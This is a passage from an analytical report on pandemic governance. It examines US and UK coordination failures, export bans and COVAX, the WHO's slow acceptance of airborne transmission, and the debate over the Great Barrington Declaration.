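Trump's management made the confusion worse, but the underlying problem was older and continued after he left office. A report on a 2019 pandemic exercise had already recommended that HHS and FEMA settle their roles. HHS also played a secondary role to the White House under President Biden, according to Federal News Network, and had not fully carried out 72 of the 115 recommendations on health emergencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had made over 15 years. By law, HHS can arrange to take operational control of other agencies' emergency medical resources, but GAO reports that HHS has never made such an agreement because its officials think national guidance is enough.

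### Fifty states in one market

Trump told governors to find their own ventilators and masks, saying the federal government was "not a shipping clerk". Governors from both parties complained that they were bidding against one another and against federal agencies (Sherman, 2020, *Are states in a bidding war over medical gear with the feds?*). Illinois's governor compared the market to the Wild West (WUSF, 2020, *Like The 'Wild West'*). New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, gave the example of New York offering $25,000 for a ventilator, California $30,000, Illinois $35,000 and Florida $40,000 (Good Morning America).

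If the sellers have 1,000 ventilators, this bidding costs the states an extra $15 million without producing any more ventilators. Higher prices can eventually bring more factories into the market, but much of the bidding was over goods that already existed, and the highest bidder was not necessarily the state with the most patients.

The federal government also took supplies that states thought they had secured. A Colorado congresswoman said that FEMA had taken over her state's order for 500 ventilators, according to Financial Advisor. Trump then announced that he was sending Colorado 100 ventilators, and credited a Republican senator who was up for re-election. Snopes' *Is Trump Admin Seizing COVID-19 Protective Equipment from States?* found that the government had never openly said it was confiscating local orders. FEMA did say that it redirected about half of each international shipment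 to the areas in greatest need. It spent $237.6 million flying in about 1.1 billion items, but the inspector general later found that they did not always go where the need was greatest, according to HSToday's summary of the audit.

Cuomo wanted a single national buyer, and makers of medical devices asked FEMA to take on that role. A single buyer would have stopped the bidding but would not have guaranteed a sensible distribution. Until 19 April, the national stockpile's managers allocated protective equipment by population. In March, New York received about 20% of the surgical masks it requested and New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95 masks it requested, though both were overwhelmed with cases. Wyoming received more than ten times as many N95 masks as it had requested, and North Dakota, which had requested nothing, received over 73,000. The managers decided to allocate by need on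 the same day that they shipped the last of the states' share.

Hospital admissions would have been a much better guide to need than population. Allocation by population does prevent a state from getting more by exaggerating its request, but admissions are also hard to exaggerate. A central buyer cannot buy well without good information, as the UK found when it bought equipment without knowing what its hospitals had.

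### A committee built for short crises

The British government had a clearer chain of command, but it kept replacing the committees in it. COBR brings ministers and officials together for emergencies such as terrorist attacks, which usually last days. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK inquiry's full volume on political decisions, officials doubted by March 2020 that COBR could "bear the weight" of a pandemic. They had no replacement ready, so they improvised.

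| Period (2020) | Where decisions were made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-March | COBR, with the health department in the lead | One department led on a problem that affected all of them |
| Mid-March to May | A daily meeting with the prime minister, and four ministerial groups | The groups overlapped, and the health secretary chaired the one that was meant to check his own department |
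| From late May | One committee for strategy and one for operations | A small group of advisers and ministers settled most questions beforehand |

The last arrangement worked best and lasted until 2022. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* agrees with Hallett that COBR was unsuited to a long crisis, but criticises her for saying little about what should replace it.

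The Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that is supposed to make the government's most important decisions, often approved what a smaller group had already decided. COBR chose the first lockdown, and the Cabinet discussed it only after Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had announced it. Ministers saw the plan for leaving that lockdown a day before its publication. They heard about the second lockdown a few hours before the announcement, when the press was already discussing it.

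Hallett accepts that a crisis can leave no time for a full debate, but suggests that a more active Cabinet might have led to earlier action. Her own evidence gives this little support. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and decided mostly by consensus, yet in October 2020 Wales took 18 days to act on the advice it received. The Scottish government, where a small group of ministers held the authority, acted fastest of the four that autumn. A comparison of only four governments proves little, but it suggests that scrutiny is a better reason than speed to involve the Cabinet. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that the small and mostly male group making the decisions gave little thought to how lockdowns would affect domestic abuse.

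### Four governments that did not trust each other

The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments have been responsible for health since 1999. The UK government could still have kept control by making emergency rules for the whole country under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But it can make these rules only if existing laws are inadequate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers chose to use public health law, under which each of the four governments makes its own rules.

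The four UK governments acted together at first. Devolved leaders attended COBR, though often with less than a day's notice, and several thought the UK government had already made the decisions. COBR did not meet between 11 May and 21 September 2020, while the four governments were choosing different ways out of lockdown. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, had asked in April for a weekly meeting, but the UK ministers responsible for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were wary, partly out of concern that regular meetings could become a "federalist trojan horse".

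Johnson told the inquiry that it would have been "optically wrong" for him to meet the first ministers regularly, as if the UK were a small European Union. He also feared that his bad relationship with Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, would encourage political point-scoring. So he left the meetings to a senior minister, Michael Gove. Most of the devolved leaders found these meetings useful, but Gove, whom Drakeford compared to a "centre forward without a team lined up behind him", could not commit the prime minister to anything.

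Johnson's worry about Sturgeon was reasonable, and Hallett concedes that his presence might have made the meetings less effective. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, said his presence made no real difference the few times he did chair them. But without the prime minister, any agreement was provisional. Gove's explanation for the summer gap in meetings, that there was less need for them, is unconvincing because the four governments had more to discuss once their rules began to differ.

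Devolution itself did not prevent cooperation. The chief medical officers of the UK's four nations met about 274 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, could not recall a significant disagreement. The four health ministers also held weekly calls, which the Welsh minister Eluned Morgan said involved an "unusual degree of trust". The doctors shared a profession and had a narrow question to answer, while the heads of government also had to think about Brexit and Scottish independence.

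### Command or clear roles?

After SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003, Taiwan prepared a Central Epidemic Command Center. It activated the center on 20 January 2020, before it had confirmed a case of COVID-19. The health minister soon took charge, with authority to direct other ministries. Within weeks the government banned mask exports, took over the output of local mask factories, and started rationing masks through pharmacies, which used health insurance cards to record each purchase. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

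Australia also had few deaths, but it had no central command. On 13 March 2020 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, and the leaders of the six states and two territories agreed to form a National Cabinet. It had no legal power over its members. The states kept control of schools, hospitals and lockdowns, and the federal government kept control of international borders and most of the money. A committee of the chief health officers from every government advised all of them together.

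The members often disagreed. Victoria closed its schools when Morrison wanted them open, and Western Australia shut its border to the rest of the country for most of two years. But the people with the power to act were in the same meeting and knew which decisions were theirs. Gove's meetings did not bring together the people with the power to act, and officials in Washington did not know which decisions were theirs.

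The comparison suggests that a country can do well without a central command if roles are clear. But both places are islands that restricted arrivals early, which probably explains more of their success than any committee. Britain is also an island, but the virus was already widespread there by the time it acted.

Clear roles did not prevent mistakes either. Australia's federal government was responsible for buying vaccines, but fewer than one in ten Australians had received both doses by the end of June 2021. Taiwan had the same command centre when an outbreak began in May 2021, but only about 1% of its people had received a first dose, and more than 800 people died that year.

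### Experiments and insurance

The main argument for leaving decisions to regional governments is the risk that a single government will make a disastrous choice for every region. Suppose that a government has a one-in-four chance of making such a choice. If one government decides for four regions of equal size, there is a 25% chance that all four suffer. If each region decides independently, the chance that all four suffer is 0.4%, but the chance that at least one does is 68%. The average number of regions that suffer is one in both cases. Decentralisation makes it less likely that every region fails, and it gives the other regions a chance to see a mistake and avoid it.

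Regional governments can protect against a central government's mistakes only if they make their own decisions and infections stay mostly within their borders. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK's four governments all locked down on the same day in March 2020 because the devolved governments relied on London to lead. State and local governments in the United States acted more independently. Six counties around San Francisco Bay ordered residents to stay at home on 16 March and California followed three days later, while the federal government never issued such an order.

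Regional differences can also help show which policies work. In the autumn of 2020, infections peaked lower in Scotland than in the rest of the UK. Between August and December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations, according to Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*. Hallett blames Wales's death rate on failed local restrictions and a hasty relaxation of the rules. She may be right, but the nations also differed in population density and in how widespread the virus was at the end of the summer.

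A deliberate trial would have taught them more. MacNamara says she had to stop a proposal to reopen English schools under differing conditions without telling families why. She objected more to the secrecy than to the trial. Norway showed that a government could run such a trial openly. In May and June 2020, researchers in Oslo randomly chose which of nearly 3,800 gym members could return to the gym. They found no sign of extra infections among those allowed back, but the city had so little virus that the result is weak evidence about gyms in a worse outbreak.

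The case for decentralisation is weakest for scarce equipment. States can learn from each other's experiments with restaurant rules, but when one state outbids its neighbour for a ventilator, it only shifts the shortage to that neighbour.

### Why countries hoard

National governments faced the same problem, with no federal government above them. France requisitioned its masks on 3 March 2020, and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment the next day. Italy had asked its EU partners for masks, and its ambassador wrote on 10 March that none had responded. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with export bans or limits on medical goods.

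A simple game with invented numbers shows why sensible governments might ban exports. Two countries make medical supplies, and each gets a benefit of 100 a month if both keep exporting. If one country bans exports, it gains 20 because goods stay at home, but the other loses 30. The loss is larger than the gain because masks do more good where an outbreak is worse, and because each country makes parts that the other needs.

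| | B keeps exporting | B bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps exporting** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 70, B gets 120 |
| **A bans exports** | A gets 120, B gets 70 | A gets 90, B gets 90 |

A does better with a ban whether B keeps exporting (120 rather than 100) or bans exports (90 rather than 70). The same is true for B, so both impose bans and get 90, although each would get 100 if both kept exporting.

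Countries that trade for years can avoid this outcome, because each can punish the other. Suppose B would answer a ban with a permanent ban of its own. A then gains 20 in the first month and loses 10 in every later month. If A values each month at a fraction d of the month before, the later losses are worth 10d/(1 − d), which exceeds the gain only if d is above two-thirds. In normal times d is that high, but a health minister whose hospitals will run out of masks this week may care much less about next month, and then the threat of retaliation no longer deters a ban.

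The threat of retaliation mattered in at least one case. In early April 2020 the White House asked 3M, an American manufacturer, to stop exporting N95 masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M replied that other countries would retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer masks. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would keep exporting and would import 166.5 million masks, mostly from its factories in China.

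A higher authority can also change governments' incentives. In mid-March the European Commission introduced a licensing system for exports from the EU, and France and Germany relaxed their restrictions on exports to their neighbours. This restored much of the trade inside the EU but moved the barrier to the EU's outer border.

The game leaves out most of the world's countries, which have few factories and therefore no exports to withhold. Other countries' export bans hurt them, and they cannot threaten to retaliate.

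### COVAX

COVAX was an attempt to get vaccines to those countries. Its organisers included the WHO and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Rich and poor countries would buy through one fund, which would spread its money over many vaccines and use its size to bargain. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. According to Gavi, up to 950 million would go free to lower-income countries, up to 950 million to countries that paid for themselves, and 100 million to refugees and others whom no government would vaccinate.

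COVAX depended on rich countries buying vaccines together, but each of them could get doses sooner by signing its own contracts. Most of the richest did so, even when they also gave money to COVAX. The fund had little cash in 2020, when manufacturers were selling their first doses, and it never gained the bargaining power its founders had hoped for.

COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine. In March 2021 India stopped most vaccine exports as its deadly second wave began. Few governments in that position would have kept exporting. The Serum Institute was also short of materials from the United States, because the priority orders that had helped Operation Warp Speed put American factories first. In April its chief executive publicly asked President Biden to lift the restrictions.

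COVAX repeatedly fell short of its delivery forecasts in 2021. In January it expected to have 640 million doses by June, but it delivered 105 million, according to Verdict. In September it cut its forecast for the whole year from about 1.9 billion to 1.4 billion (Paton, 2021, *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*). An evaluation published by Gavi found that COVAX missed its 2021 delivery target by more than a billion doses, and attributed the shortfall to early buying by rich countries, India's halt on vaccine exports and possibly manufacturers giving COVAX low priority.

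The Bureau of Investigative Journalism calculated in *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) that COVAX had supplied only 5% of doses given worldwide by October of that year. Some deliveries arrived months late or with little notice, and some governments had to throw away doses that were about to expire.

COVAX delivered more than 1.7 billion doses to 146 countries, by Gavi's count, and obtained the lowest prices on the market for poorer countries. Many of those countries would have had far fewer doses without it. But most of its deliveries came after June 2021, when the deadliest months of the pandemic had passed, so they saved fewer lives than they would have earlier.

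### Blame

Unlike export bans, which kept goods at home, the quarrel between the United States and China brought neither country any medical benefit. On 12 March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Days later Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". The G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement that month because the United States insisted on the phrase "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until 1 July to back a global ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO and the United States refused.

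Trump suspended American payments to the WHO on 14 April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 6 July. The United States was the WHO's largest funder, providing roughly 15% of its budget. Trump accused the WHO of trusting China too much, and some evidence supported him. On 14 January the WHO had passed on a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press later showed that WHO officials complained in private about missing data while the organisation publicly praised China's openness. The Independent Panel concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did.

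But the WHO cannot enter a country or demand its data without that government's consent. Its leaders flattered China partly because they needed Chinese cooperation, and cutting their budget did not give them more power. The suspension came when poorer countries depended most on the WHO's advice and supplies. It also weakened American influence over the reforms that Trump said he wanted. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, before it took effect. A second American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

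China's response to Australia showed other countries that criticizing China could hurt their trade. In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic, including the virus's origin. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed tariffs of about 80% on barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed.

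The timing, the ambassador's remarks and the range of goods make retaliation the most likely explanation for these trade measures. China said that they were ordinary trade disputes, and its barley investigation did date from 2018. Relations had also been poor since that year, when Australia excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. On 19 May the WHO's member states, including China, still approved a milder European resolution calling for an impartial evaluation of the international response. More than 100 countries had sponsored it, which made it much harder for China to punish any one of them.

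### What survived

Some cooperation continued throughout. In March 2020 the US Federal Reserve offered to supply dollars to 14 foreign central banks, mostly through arrangements it had used in 2008. It did so partly because a shortage of dollars abroad would have hurt American markets. Researchers also ran international trials, including the WHO's Solidarity trial and REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments that had been running in several countries since 2016. Its founders had designed it to switch to testing treatments for a pandemic disease, and it helped show that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, saves lives among patients severely ill with COVID-19.

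Scientists also shared millions of genome sequences of the virus, mostly through a database called GISAID. Sharing a sequence is easier than sharing a mask because the sender keeps a copy. In the game above, the gain from withholding would be close to zero, so players would not be tempted to hoard.

Scientists and countries that share information quickly can still be penalised for it. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the first genome on 11 January 2020 without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana quickly reported the Omicron variant. Within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, a region that had received few vaccines. This treatment gave other governments a reason to report the next variant more slowly. Negotiators of the 2025 pandemic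 agreement later tried to link the sharing of samples to a share of the vaccines made from them, a promise that South Africa's scientists did not have in 2021.

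## Why did health authorities take so long to accept airborne transmission?

Scientists published the virus's genome within weeks of the first known cases, but health agencies took more than a year to explain properly how it passed between people. In early 2020 the WHO and most governments told people to keep their distance and wash their hands because they believed the virus spread through large droplets and contaminated surfaces. Many scientists who study particles in air suspected airborne transmission, infection from breathing in small particles that stay suspended and can build up indoors.

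### Droplets and aerosols

People release wet particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk or cough. In still air, a small particle's falling speed rises with the square of its diameter, so a particle twice as wide falls about four times as fast. The table gives rough times for particles to fall 1.5 metres, about the height of an adult's mouth. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.

| Diameter | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
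|---|---|
| 100 microns | 5 seconds |
| 50 microns | 20 seconds |
| 10 microns | 8 minutes |
| 5 microns | 33 minutes |
| 1 micron | 12 hours or more |

In real rooms particles often stay up longer, because they shrink as their water evaporates and air currents carry the smaller ones around.

If large droplets cause most infections, keeping a metre or two apart is good protection, a surgical mask is enough for a nurse, and opening a window makes little difference. If people mostly inhale the virus in airborne particles, distance still helps, since the particles are densest near the person who exhaled them, but it cannot protect someone who spends hours in a stuffy room with that person. Ventilation becomes much more important, and because surgical masks leak at the sides, a nurse would need a respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters the air (FFP3 in Britain, N95 in the United States).

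A standard formula puts each person's chance of infection in a room with well-mixed air at 1 − e^(−D), where D is the average number of infectious doses people there breathe in. D rises with the time they spend in the room and is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air.

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale, a choir in Washington State, rehearsed for two and a half hours. One had cold symptoms. The singers used hand sanitiser and avoided handshakes, yet 52 of the other 60 developed confirmed or probable COVID-19, and two people died. By the formula, an infection rate of 87% means that each singer received an average of about two infectious doses. With twice as much clean air, about 38 singers would have caught the virus, and with four times as much, about 24. The outbreak could not prove airborne transmission by itself, because the singers also shared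 snacks, stacked chairs and sat close together. But droplets and contaminated surfaces seem unlikely to have infected so many people in one evening.

### The five-micron line

The 29 March 2020 version of WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* defined particles wider than 5–10 microns as respiratory droplets and those under 5 microns as "droplet nuclei", which float. But a particle just over 5 microns wide takes about half an hour to fall to the floor. William Wells, the American engineer who developed the distinction in the 1930s, put the boundary near 100 microns.

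A team at Virginia Tech, including the historian Thomas Ewing and the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr, traced the smaller number to research on how small a particle must be to reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis usually has to get that far to infect someone, and Wells's later experiments showed that only very small particles carried it there. According to the team, health officials later mistook this limit for the size below which particles float rather than fall.

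The citations behind the CDC's definition support the same conclusion. They lead to a 1946 paper by Duguid, who took the figure from a 1942 paper by Hatch. Hatch described where particles settle in the airways but gave no data. The coronavirus can also infect the nose and throat, so the particle size that matters for tuberculosis was a poor guide to which particles could spread the coronavirus.

### Four years of revisions

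In the first version of its brief on transmission, published on 27 March 2020, the WHO said that the virus spread through droplets and contact, and that droplets were a danger within one metre. The next day it posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media.

Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane, and other scientists tried to change the WHO's mind in a video call on 3 April. On 6 July she and Donald Milton, an American expert on airborne infection, published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding in public buildings. Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

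In September 2020 the CDC posted a statement that the virus commonly spread through the air, then withdrew it within days and said it had published a draft by mistake. On 5 October it accepted that airborne transmission sometimes happened. The WHO added inhaled aerosols to its public explanation of how the virus spreads on 30 April 2021, and a week later the CDC put inhalation first in its list of routes. In April 2024 the WHO proposed new terms that drop the distinction between droplets and aerosols. Under these terms, people exhale "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes, and any disease these particles carry spreads "through the air".

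Health authorities changed their advice on masks for the public before they accepted airborne transmission. On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, and the WHO followed on 5 June. By then it was clear that people without symptoms could infect others, which was reason enough to recommend masks even if the virus was not airborne. A large trial in Bangladesh later found that villages encouraged to wear surgical masks had about 11% fewer symptomatic infections, although fewer than half of the villagers wore them properly.

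British hospitals changed more slowly. Their guidance came from the Infection Prevention and Control (IPC) Cell, a group of officials and specialists from the UK's four nations. The cell reserved FFP3 respirators mainly for intensive care and for a list of procedures it believed produced aerosols, such as inserting a breathing tube. Most other staff wore surgical masks, even next to coughing patients. Greater Manchester Hazards Centre, a campaign group, says in *The Inquiry Must Convert COVID-19 IPC Findings into Law* (2026) that the droplet assumption stayed in the guidance for more than fifteen months. One version of the guidance required respirators for infections that spread "wholly" by the airborne route. The UK Health Security Agency told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the cell later deleted that word.

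The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which covers health care, calls the initial guidance "flawed" because it did not properly consider airborne transmission. In her statement on the full report, Hallett said that fundamental flaws in the UK's approach had put patients and staff at risk.

### Was the evidence mixed?

In the spring of 2020, several findings seemed to count against airborne transmission. The WHO cited a review of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission. A typical COVID-19 patient infected two or three other people, while a patient with measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, infects 12 to 18 where nobody is immune. Most people who lived with a COVID-19 patient did not catch the virus. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material in hospital air but had trouble growing live virus from the samples.

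These facts were weaker evidence against airborne transmission than they seemed. Tuberculosis is airborne yet spreads much less easily than measles. Although patients infected two or three people on average, most infected one person or nobody, while a few infected dozens, usually indoors. Contact tracers who looked only for people within two metres of a patient were unlikely to find anyone infected across a room. By August a team in Florida had grown live virus from hospital air more than two metres from patients.

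The agencies' other defence is that "airborne" has a narrower meaning in hospitals, where the label requires respirators and special isolation rooms. Lisa Ritchie, who led infection control at NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that long-range transmission is typical of diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. She called the size difference between aerosols and droplets "an academic consideration" that staff could not use on a ward. The Health Security Agency also told the inquiry that particle size was not a helpful measure, because transmission also depends on conditions in the room.

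Ritchie is right that nurses cannot measure particles, and the narrow meaning of "airborne" explains how careful people could deny that the virus spread that way. But that meaning is a poor defence of the WHO's post, which was written for a public that would take the word in its ordinary sense. It also does not justify the advice on masks, because aerosols that travel less than two metres can still reach a nurse at the bedside.

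### Explanations for the delay

A shortage of respirators is the simplest explanation and probably mattered in March 2020, but it does not account for the whole delay. England's stockpile was running out, and hospitals could not have followed advice to wear FFP3 masks on every COVID-19 ward. That same month, however, the CDC told American hospitals that surgical masks were an acceptable alternative while respirators were short, which it could do without claiming the two were equally good. UK supplies of protective equipment were stable by June 2020, yet the guidance stayed much the same for another year. The shortage also does not explain why authorities kept quiet about opening windows.

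The burden of proof explains more of the delay. The WHO treated droplets as the default route and asked for strong evidence before adding another. Doctors in Unite's *Where's the evidence Dr Nabarro* (2023), a campaigning doctors' statement, says the authorities never supplied comparable evidence for droplets. The standards were clearly unequal, although "never" is too strong. This imbalance had a long history. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, argued that close contact caused most infections and that fear of bad air distracted people from hygiene. He was right about many diseases, but his successors came to treat infection at close range as evidence of droplets, even though people also inhale the most aerosol at close range.

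Accepting airborne transmission would also have been expensive for hospitals, which would have had to buy respirators and improve their ventilation. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the agencies were slow to recommend cheap precautions too. The British government's slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and the government did not add "fresh air" until March 2021. Japan did better, before the science was settled. In early March 2020, its expert panel noticed that clusters of cases came from closed spaces, crowded places and close conversation, and told people to avoid all three.

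Aerosol scientists and infection-control specialists also had little contact. Most of the WHO's advisers on infection control came from hospital medicine, and few had studied how particles move in a room. In Britain, however, the government received the relevant advice. Barry Jones, a doctor who chaired an alliance of health workers' organisations, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a SAGE subgroup advised on aerosol spread on 14 April 2020, setting the boundary between aerosols and droplets at 100 microns, and that those who wrote the hospital guidance ignored it. His alliance campaigned for better masks, so he is not neutral, but other events support his account. In late 2020 the Cabinet Office released videos that showed the virus lingering in indoor air, while the IPC Cell's hospital guidance kept most staff in surgical masks.

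NHS England's lawyers acknowledged to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that there was evidence that decision-making roles around the cell had been unclear. Advice from another field has little effect if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

Reluctance to reverse a public statement is the hardest explanation to test because officials rarely admit to it, but the WHO's revisions are consistent with it. After saying the virus was "not airborne", the WHO took 103 days to say it could not rule out airborne transmission, 398 days to list inhaled aerosols among the ways the virus spreads, and over four years to replace the categories that had caused the confusion. It made the second change, in April 2021, on a Q&A page without a press conference. A cautious body slowly gathering evidence might have done the same. But Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist until 2022, said as she left that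 she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

The unequal burden of proof probably did the most to delay acceptance of airborne transmission, because it affected the WHO, the CDC and the British agencies. Unclear responsibility better explains why British hospital guidance lagged behind what the government was telling the public.

### What the delay cost

There is no reliable estimate of how many people the delay killed. The Greater Manchester Hazards Centre says health workers faced six times the infection risk of the general population, but their risk would have been above average under any guidance because they spent their days with infected patients.

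Ben Cooper and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2023 that patients caught between 95,000 and 167,000 infections in English hospitals from June 2020 to early 2021, which gives some idea of what was at stake. Transmission was higher in hospitals with fewer single rooms and less space per bed. The virus building up in the air could explain this, but crowded hospitals also have more contact between patients.

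Evidence from schools is similar. A CDC study of 169 primary schools in Georgia in late 2020 found 39% fewer cases in those that had improved their ventilation. The schools chose their own precautions, so those that improved ventilation may also have differed in other ways. Even if ventilation had only half that effect, a year's delay in recommending it would have caused many avoidable infections.

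Some effort went into cleaning surfaces instead. New York closed its subway for part of every night from May 2020 to May 2021, largely to disinfect the trains. In April 2021 the CDC estimated that touching a contaminated surface generally carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection.

The benefit of better masks in hospitals is less certain. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear surgical masks or N95 respirators during routine care of COVID-19 patients. The virus infected 10.5% of the surgical mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group. The result is compatible with surgical masks being somewhat better or much worse, and infections that workers caught at home would have hidden part of any difference. At a Cambridge hospital, staff on COVID-19 wards caught the virus far more often than colleagues elsewhere until the hospital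 gave them FFP3 respirators, and then the rates became similar. That study only compared one hospital before and after the change, but respirators filter small airborne particles better than surgical masks do, so they very probably help people who wear them properly.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Hallett (2026) recommends that the UK have a body like the IPC Cell ready for the next pandemic, with experts on how viruses spread as well as clinicians. She says its guidance should cover every plausible route of transmission until the evidence rules one out. She also wants the national manuals to base the risk on the room and the setting as well as the procedure.

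She was more cautious about equipment. *'Almost superhuman' staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that she found no conclusive evidence for adopting FFP3 respirators, which disappointed the British Medical Association, the doctors' union. Susan Hopkins of the Health Security Agency had told the inquiry that the evidence for their superiority was weak. If so, it is odd that the guidance reserved them for the procedures thought to be most dangerous. There are real arguments against giving them to everyone, since they are uncomfortable and each wearer needs a fit test. But a rule that assumes airborne spread until someone disproves it loses much of its value if staff must wait for conclusive trials before they get respirators.

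In April 2026 CATA (2026), the alliance that Jones chaired, complained that the national manuals still relied on the droplet model outside the listed procedures. In June NHS Scotland (2026) argued for abandoning the old terms, warning that keeping them would tie its guidance to a model that international bodies now consider scientifically flawed. On 14 September the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) set out how the government had considered each of Hallett's ten recommendations and what further action it would take.

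## How were experts who opposed official policy treated?

The scientists who warned of airborne transmission wanted health authorities to do more, and they turned out to be largely right. The best-known dissenters, who wanted governments to restrict people less, have a more mixed record.

### The declaration and the reply

On 4 October 2020 three professors signed a one-page statement in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They were Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard; Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford; and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. They wrote it after a meeting at a libertarian think tank, the American Institute for Economic Research, according to PolitiFact's *Great Barrington herd immunity document*.

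The Great Barrington Declaration, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published as evidence, begins with the harm that restrictions were doing. Fewer children were getting routine vaccines, fewer people were having cancer screening, and the burden fell most heavily on the young and the working class. The declaration then points out that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young. It argues that every population would eventually reach herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that infections stop growing, and that governments should minimise deaths and social harm until then. It proposes "focused protection", in which people at low risk return to normal life at once and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society protects those at high risk.

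The Great Barrington Declaration's practical suggestions were brief. It recommended that nursing homes employ staff who were already immune, test other staff often and rotate staff less. It also recommended that retired people have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. For multigenerational households, it said only that public health professionals could work out suitable measures.

Almost 6,300 scientists and doctors had signed the Great Barrington Declaration by 7 October 2020, according to The BMJ. Anyone could sign online, and a broadcaster found a "Dr. Johnny Bananas" on the list. But the named co-signers included specialists such as Simon Wood, an Edinburgh statistician who later disputed the modelling of England's first lockdown.

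The reply came in *The Lancet* on 15 October. Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Their letter became known as the John Snow Memorandum, after the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. It made four main objections:

- Nobody knew how long immunity lasted after infection, so the result might be repeated epidemics and not an end to the pandemic.
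- Up to 30% of people in some regions were vulnerable, and isolating that many for months was impractical and unethical.
- No country had managed to confine a large outbreak to one part of its population.
- Younger people could also die or suffer long illness, and enough of them would fall ill to overwhelm hospitals.

The John Snow Memorandum, written by 31 researchers, called on governments to push infections down to a level that testing and contact tracing could control, and to keep them there until vaccines arrived "within the coming months". It was right about the vaccines but too pessimistic about immunity. Infection turned out to give most people lasting protection against severe illness, though much less against reinfection. Neither the memorandum nor the Great Barrington Declaration tried to estimate what its own policy would cost.

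### Could focused protection have worked?

If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the epidemic stops growing once 1 − 1/3, or 67%, of people are immune. If a country shields a vulnerable 30% of its population, about 95% of everyone else has to catch the virus to reach that threshold. The epidemic might die down earlier while the vulnerable stayed apart, but it could start again when they mixed with everyone else again.

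Gabriela Gomes, a mathematician who co-signed the declaration, had argued that the herd immunity threshold might be only 10–20%. People with the most contacts or the least resistance tend to catch a virus first, so their immunity slows it more than an average person's would. This effect is real, but London had a large winter wave even though an antibody survey suggested that about 13% of Londoners had caught the virus by the summer. The Alpha variant explains part of that wave.

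Many people would have died even if older people had been perfectly protected. If two-thirds of the roughly 275 million Americans under 65 had caught the virus and it had killed one in 1,000 of them, about 180,000 would have died. Most Americans under 65 did eventually catch the virus, but many of them had been able to get a vaccine first.

Protection could not have been perfect, because somebody has to look after people who need care. The table is for a hypothetical care home with 40 staff who catch the virus at the same rate as their neighbours. The first two rows use infection rates in England in mid-September and late October 2020, and the third uses roughly the rate in London at the turn of the year.

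| People infected in the community | Chance that at least one of 40 staff is infected | Same, if tests keep 70% of infected staff at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in 90 | 36% | 13% |
| 1 in 30 | 74% | 33% |

Testing staff helps a great deal, as the declaration said. But a nursing home that tests its staff while the virus is common is in about as much danger as one that does no testing while the virus is fairly rare, so letting infections rise among the young undoes much of the protection of the old.

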